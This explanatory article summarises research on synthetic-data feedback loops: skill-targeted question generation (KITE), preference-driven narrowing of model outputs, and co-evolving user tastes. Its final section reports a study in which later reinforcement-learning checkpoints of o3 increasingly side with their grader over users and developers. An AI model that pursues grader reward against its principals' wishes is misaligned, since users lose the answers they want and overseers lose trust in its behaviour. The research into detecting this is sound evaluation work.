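Selection can also apply to the questions instead of the answers. A model that writes its own practice questions tends to favour what it already does well, and an average score may hide the effect. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model on requests and good responses to them). After Llama 3 8B trained on accumulated synthetic maths problems, its estimated mastery rose in skills that were already strong, such as handling data and money, and fell in weak ones, including algebra and scheduling.

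To estimate mastery, Luo and colleagues had a language model list the skills each question requires. They then applied DINA, a method from educational testing. It assumes that a test-taker who has every required skill answers correctly 90% of the time, and that one who lacks any of them does so 10% of the time. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to calculate the probability that the tested model has each skill.

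This measure can exaggerate small changes. For questions that require a single skill, each right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by nine and each wrong one divides them by nine. If the odds start even, a model that gets five of eight such questions right has an estimated 99% chance of having mastered the skill. If it gets three right, the estimate is 1%. Some of the apparent polarisation could therefore come from the measure. Luo and colleagues treat the scores as a rough guide for generating data, and no human expert checked the list of skills.

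A proposed remedy called KITE selects questions in two stages. The model first writes 2,000 questions aimed at its weakest skills, using a sampling rule that makes less likely words more common. It then answers each question ten times. If the answers all mean the same thing, the model probably has little to learn from the question, and if they differ wildly, the question may be too hard for it. KITE therefore picks 500 questions whose answers vary moderately. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini checks and corrects the answers, and the developer adds them to the earlier data and fine-tunes the original model again.

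The table shows average accuracy on four tests of maths and science after five rounds. Self-Instruct is an older method in which a model writes new tasks from a few examples.

| Model | Start | Human data only | Self-Instruct | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.1% | 71.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.5% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.3% | 47.5% | 46.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.5% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 45.2% |
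| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 59.2% |

Adding Self-Instruct questions to the human data made every model slightly worse than the human data alone. With KITE, the models scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than with human data alone. These gains are small but consistent across the five models. In a longer run with Llama 3.2, the gains continued for nine rounds but slowed.

Targeting weak skills mattered most. Without that step, Llama 3 8B averaged 43.2%, slightly below its starting point. Luo and colleagues did not remeasure the individual skills after using KITE, so it is unknown whether algebra and scheduling recovered. The experiment also does not show that a model can improve unaided, because GPT-5 mini supplied correct answers throughout. All the synthetic methods had the same help, so the comparison between them is fair.

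### What repeated selection drives the model towards

People usually choose among a model's outputs by preference rather than with a pass-or-fail test, and the next model learns from their choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) shows that if the preferences stay fixed, repeated selection pushes the model to maximise them, even though nobody trains it on a reward directly.

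A simple rule shows how this removes variety. Suppose that each output *x* has a reward *r*(*x*), and that users choose among a large number of candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(*τ* · *r*(*x*)). A larger *τ* means that they choose more sharply. If each model trains only on the latest choices, then after *t* rounds

*p_t*(*x*) is proportional to *p*₀(*x*) · exp(*tτ* · *r*(*x*)).

A small, constant advantage therefore compounds. If a style makes up 1% of the outputs and users favour it by 22% over the rest, it grows to half of the outputs after 23 rounds and 99% after 46. The mix of outputs stops changing only when everything the model still produces has the same reward.

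A strict correctness check does less to narrow the range of correct solutions. It gives every correct solution to a problem the same reward, so with unlimited samples it does not change their relative frequencies. A judge that also gives extra marks for style shifts those frequencies toward the solutions it scores higher.

When users select which synthetic data to keep, real data limit the narrowing but don't bring the model back to the real distribution. Suppose that two kinds of picture, A and B, are equally common in the real data, and that user selection doubles the odds of A in each round's synthetic data. With a synthetic share *s* of 0.5, A settles at 64% of the model's output. With *s* = 0.9 it settles at 91%, and with *s* = 1 it reaches 100%. Without selection, the real data would bring A back to 50% for any *s* below 1.

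### When the users' preferences change too

People's tastes also respond to what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in the loop by moving users' preferences a little towards the average features of the new model's outputs after each round.

If all the training data are synthetic, any distinct kind of output can become the only one, depending on the starting conditions, and users' preferences then settle on it too. Wei and colleagues prove that a kind of output takes over if its initial share is large enough and users' preferences are already close to it. This condition is conservative, since the required initial share is always above 75%.

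In experiments on CIFAR-10, researchers repeatedly retrained an image generator whose output initially contained about 10% of each of the ten classes. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes made up more than 95% of the images after 20 rounds. The output shifted towards cats instead when the users initially preferred cats.

With enough real data, all runs approach the same combination of model and preferences, wherever they start. This is guaranteed if the loop is a contraction, meaning that any two starting points move closer together every round. The more sensitive the users' selections are to changes in the model or in preferences, the smaller the synthetic share must be to meet this condition. Sensitivity here is the most that the selected data can change per unit change in the model, plus twice the most that they can change per unit change in preferences.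 The synthetic share multiplied by this sum must be below 1.

The condition appears to be far stricter than necessary. Even if users choose almost at random, it limits the synthetic share to one sixth. The limit falls to about 0.3% at *τ* = 1 and to less than one in ten billion at *τ* = 5, the value used in the experiments. Yet in those experiments, the classes stayed close to equal for 20 rounds with a synthetic share of 10%, from both starting preferences.

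A developer can also choose the real data to offset the users' preferences. Wei and colleagues set a minimum of 8% for each of four classes treated as expensive to collect, then calculated the cheapest mixture of real images that should maintain it. With this mixture and a synthetic share of 0.67, all four classes were above the minimum after 20 rounds. An even mixture of real images also met the minimum at a synthetic share of 0.2, although the calculated mixture cost about a third less, but it did not meet the minimum at 0.5. These simulations used fixed rules for how people choose and change their minds, so they do not show how quickly real tastes would shift.

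### Drift that ability tests miss

Reinforcement learning is also a form of repeated selection, in which a grader scores the model's answers. It helped spread goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models. Those metaphors were easy to see in the text, but a change in whose wishes a model tries to satisfy is harder to notice.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

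An ordinary test of ability cannot detect this, because the grader rewards the correct answer and the user wants it too. The difference appears only when the grader would reward an answer the user doesn't want, so an evaluator has to construct such cases and give the same ones to every saved version of the model.
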